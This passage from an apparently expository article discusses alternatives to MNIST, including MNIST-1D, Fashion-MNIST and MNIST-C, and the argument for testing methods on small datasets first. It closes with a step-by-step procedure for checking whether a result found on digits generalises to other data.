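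Greydanus and Kobak (2024), in *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D*, made the data smaller instead. They ask how much deep learning research has to be done at large scale, given the time, money and electricity this takes. Their dataset, MNIST-1D, has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Each example is a program-generated list of 40 numbers, so the whole set contains 200,000 numbers, compared with 55 million in MNIST.

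MNIST-1D separates types of model far better than either image dataset. In the 2020 version of *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D*, a linear classifier got 32% of the test examples right, an MLP 68% and a CNN 94%. On MNIST all three score above 90%. The CNN's lead comes from the order of the 40 numbers in each example, and it disappears when every example is shuffled in the same way. A student can see in a few minutes what a hidden layer and convolution each add. Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning* now uses MNIST-1D as a core teaching dataset, according to Greydanus and Kobak in *The MNIST-1D Dataset*.

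MNIST-1D also reproduces several effects that researchers know from larger networks:

- lottery tickets, small parts of a network that can be trained alone from their original starting weights and do about as well as the whole
- double descent, in which test error falls as a network grows, rises around the size at which it can just fit the training data, then falls again
- learning the shape of the activation function itself, instead of choosing it by hand
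- guillotine regularization, in which a network trained without labels gives more useful features after someone cuts off its last layers.

Each experiment takes minutes, often without a graphics processor. The experiments are good evidence that these effects don't require large models, but weaker evidence that small data would lead researchers to new effects, because Greydanus and Kobak knew what they were looking for.

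*Omniscaling to MNIST*, a post by a member of the team that discovered subliminal learning, makes a stronger claim for small experiments. It proposes that a safety method meant for powerful future systems should also work on MNIST, because a method that works only on today's language models may depend on features that later systems lack. The post also argues that small experiments are fast, citing code that trains 256 networks for ten passes each in 15 seconds on one graphics processor.

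The post gives an example of a finding that carried over, from work on unlearning, which means training a model to behave as if it didn't know something. The author's colleagues took a network that could read all ten digits and trained it until its outputs almost matched those of a network that had seen only 0s and 1s. The retrained network then relearned the other eight digits much more easily than the network it imitated, so the knowledge was still in its weights. Later experiments on language models found essentially the same thing. Easy pixels and centring don't explain the difference between the two digit networks, because both had those advantages.

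A commenter on *Omniscaling to MNIST* objects that a linear classifier can nearly solve MNIST, so the task doesn't require a network to do anything interesting, and researchers who insist on it will throw away good ideas. The author's own decision not to pursue reverse engineering of networks' computations illustrates the risk. In 2022 the author asked whether it could work on MNIST and concluded that a small MLP might contain no understandable algorithm. Pearce and colleagues have since found readable patterns in the weights of digit networks, though they had to change the hidden layer. When an idea fails on digits, it may only mean that nobody has found the right version of it.

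The author accepts that the rule is false taken literally, because language models use structure that digits don't have and some abilities appear only in large models. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) also value simple settings that can be solved completely with mathematics, but they expect a good theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. If they are right, a counterexample on digits would not refute such a theory. MNIST works better as a quick first test than as a requirement.

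### Replacements for different purposes

The best replacement for MNIST depends on why MNIST was unsuitable. The error rates below come from ordinary classifiers and are not the lowest reported. Those for EMNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST and Kannada-MNIST are approximate.

| Dataset | Size | Typical error | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 images of clothing, 10 classes | 10% to 13% | Harder classes and shaded pixels, with no change to the code |
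| EMNIST | Over 800,000 letters and digits | 5% to 10% on letters | More classes of handwriting |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 70,000 Japanese characters, 10 classes | 5% for a simple CNN | Classes that each include very different shapes |
| Kannada-MNIST | 70,000 digits, 10 classes | 3% for a CNN | Testing explanations on people who can't read the digits |
| MNIST-C | 15 altered versions of the MNIST test set | 2% to 44% for a simple CNN, depending on the change | Distribution shift |
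| Morpho-MNIST | 70,000 digits with measured thickness, slant and size | Similar to MNIST on unaltered digits | Checking whether a model has learned known features |
| MNIST-1D | 5,000 lists of 40 numbers, 10 classes | 68% linear, 32% MLP, 6% CNN | Comparing types of network quickly |

EMNIST comes in several versions. The Letters version merges capital and small letters into 26 classes (*In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization*, 2023). Xiao and colleagues point out that the extra classes require changing the network's output layer, so EMNIST is slightly less convenient than datasets with ten classes.

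Several of these datasets share MNIST's other peculiarities. Xiao and colleagues made Fashion-MNIST by trimming the background from each product photograph, scaling the longer side to 28 pixels, centring the image and reversing light and dark. The clothes fill more of the frame than digits do and have real shading, but they are still single centred objects on a blank background. The Japanese and Kannada characters are also centred pen strokes with few grey pixels. Testing a method on MNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST and Kannada-MNIST therefore doesn't show whether it can handle off-centre objects, cluttered backgrounds or shading.

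Researchers still use MNIST. Hajnal still calls it a fundamental benchmark, and *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) uses it together with Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (November 2026) uses it to test whether an attacker can exploit pixels whose values are close to a threshold. Researchers also use its replacements. *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) compares networks on MNIST-1D, and *Convolutional Neural Networks and Vision Transformers for Fashion MNIST Classification* (2024) found Fashion-MNIST in about 53% of recent papers on classifying fashion images. These examples don't show what share of all machine learning papers still rely on digits.

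### Checking a result before relying on it

Whether a finding needs testing beyond digits depends on what it is supposed to show. If the claim is that something can happen, one clear case on digits may be enough. For example, an attribution method that highlights the meaningless square in BlockMNIST has failed, even if it works on other data. A claim that something usually happens, or that one method is better than another, needs other data. Rankings on the official test set mostly held on the digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered, but those digits came from the same pool of writers, so this doesn't show whether the rankings hold on other kinds of data.

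The next step is to train and score a linear baseline in the same way. If it shows the same effect, the result doesn't depend on hidden layers and may not be evidence about deep networks. If the baseline already scores almost as well as the new method, the task is too easy to show what the method adds.

The third step is to ask whether the effect could come from one of the properties above. Suppose a researcher removes half the weights from an MLP with 300 hidden units, loses almost no accuracy and concludes that networks have far more weights than they need. Of the MLP's 238,200 weights, 115,200, or 48%, connect to pixels outside the central 20 by 20 box. Removing them would reduce accuracy on digits only slightly because that border is nearly blank, so the experiment would provide hardly any evidence about photographs.

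The researcher can often check this by changing the digits themselves. They could put each digit at a random place in the frame, retrain the network and remove half its weights again. If accuracy now drops, the blank border was the explanation. This comparison is cleaner than switching to photographs, which changes many things at once.

A second dataset should then lack the suspected property.

| The effect may depend on | Change to the digits | Second dataset |
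|---|---|---|
| A task that is nearly linear | None that is simple | MNIST-1D |
| Nearly black and white pixels | Lower the contrast or add shading | Fashion-MNIST, then CIFAR-10 |
| Centring | Shift each digit at random | The shifted digits in MNIST-C, then CIFAR-10 |
| A blank background | Put pictures behind the digits | CIFAR-10 |
| Classes that people can check by eye | None | Kannada-MNIST or Kuzushiji-MNIST |

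Before running the second experiment, the researcher should write down which result would count against the claim. Otherwise, they may attribute a failure to the difficulty of the new data and keep the conclusion. In the pruning example, the researcher could decide that a loss of more than two points on CIFAR-10 would refute the claim.

Results on images cannot settle a claim about language models. *Omniscaling to MNIST* suggests TinyStories or SimpleStories, collections of simple stories that small language models can train on quickly. These are a sensible next step for an idea that has worked on digits, but some abilities, such as doing AI research, can only be studied in models large enough to have them.
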